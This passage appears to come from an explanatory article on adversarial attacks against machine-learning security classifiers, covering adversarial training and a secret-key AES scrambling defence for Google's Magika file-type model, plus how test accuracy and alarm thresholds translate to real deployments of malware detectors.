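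Accuracy in identifying the types of unaltered files fell from 99% with no altered examples in training to 97% at $k = 10$ and below 90% at $k = 15$. In a million files with the same mix of types as the test set, errors would rise from 10,000 to 30,000 and then to more than 100,000.

Training made the model more robust to attacks that changed only a few bytes, but attacks that changed more than $k$ bytes succeeded nearly 100% of the time. Nasr and colleagues don't specify how many substitute models this test used. In another experiment, attacks built with a single substitute fooled an ordinary retrained model only 35% of the time with ten changed bytes, so the nearly 100% success rate against the hardened models probably reflects a stronger attack.

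A training attack that ignored domain constraints may also explain part of the lost accuracy. Nasr and colleagues don't say whether their attack changed only bytes that each format ignores. If it could also change the bytes that mark a file as a PDF, the model would have had to recognize PDFs without some of the most useful evidence. They suggest training tailored to each file format as future work, so the experiment doesn't show how much accuracy constrained training would lose.

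### Transfer attacks and a secret key

Nasr and colleagues dropped adversarial training because of its cost in accuracy, and because attackers could train substitutes in the same way. They also tried several ways of making the private model differ from anything an attacker could build:

- Retraining with different random settings. One substitute rarely fooled the new model, but altered files that fooled several substitutes at once transferred much better.
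- Changing the network's architecture. This reduced transfer further, though substitutes with varied architectures recovered some of the attack's success.
- Reading bytes from secret positions in the file. With up to 4,096 substitutes, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time. An attacker who could test files on the private model needed less computation.
- Training the public model so that its gradients point in different directions from the private model's. This helped against one substitute but much less against several.

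The defence Google adopted scrambles a file's bytes before they reach the network. It divides the input into 16-byte blocks and applies one round of AES, a standard encryption method, with a secret key. The private model learns to recognize file types from the scrambled input. An attacker who knows the method but not the key can't predict exactly how changing the file will change the network's input.

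To test the defence, Nasr and colleagues trained 512 substitute models with other keys and looked for changes that fooled them all. This attack succeeded only about 20% of the time, even with 50 bytes changed. They report that one round of AES adds less than a microsecond per file and has little effect on accuracy, but that further rounds reduce accuracy significantly.

This fits the principle Carlini and colleagues recommend, since the design can be public as long as the key stays secret. But the defence doesn't necessarily remove the model's errors. Attacking the private model directly works better than transferring files from substitutes, and changing many bytes at random can still cause mistakes. As with XOR features, the defence mainly makes errors harder to find, which is more useful here because the attacker has no copy of the model.

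### Test accuracy and deployment

Errors have different consequences in the two systems. The competition counted benign apps that a detector flagged as malware, and each false alarm could block a legitimate app or take up an analyst's time. An error by Magika sends a file to the wrong scanner, which may do no harm if the file is benign but can lead to a missed detection if it is malware. A drop in Magika's accuracy from 99% to 97% therefore can't be converted into a number of false alarms or missed detections without testing the rest of the pipeline.

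The competition's mix of apps also differs from what a deployed system would receive, with one malicious app for every four benign ones. At that ratio, 95% of DeepTrust's alarms were correct. With one malicious app per thousand benign ones, 7% would be correct, compared with 18% for DREBIN. An operator who expects few attacks might reasonably prefer DREBIN, even though it detected none of the malware after 100 feature changes.

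Magika's test set had ten files of each of 113 types. If a model began failing on every PDF but did not otherwise change, its accuracy would drop by at most 0.9 percentage points, although a mail service might receive PDFs constantly. Most of the two-point loss at $k = 10$ could also come from file types that people rarely send. Accuracy for each type, weighted by how often it appears in real mail, would be more informative.

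An operator also has to choose the alarm threshold before knowing which inputs are malicious. In the PyPI experiment, every version of the detector raised between 1,210 and 1,220 false alarms on the first stream, so Montaruli and colleagues probably set the thresholds using the labelled live data. A threshold set on the benchmark could have produced quite a different number of false alarms. A better test would fix the threshold on earlier data and count the false alarms and missed attacks in later traffic.
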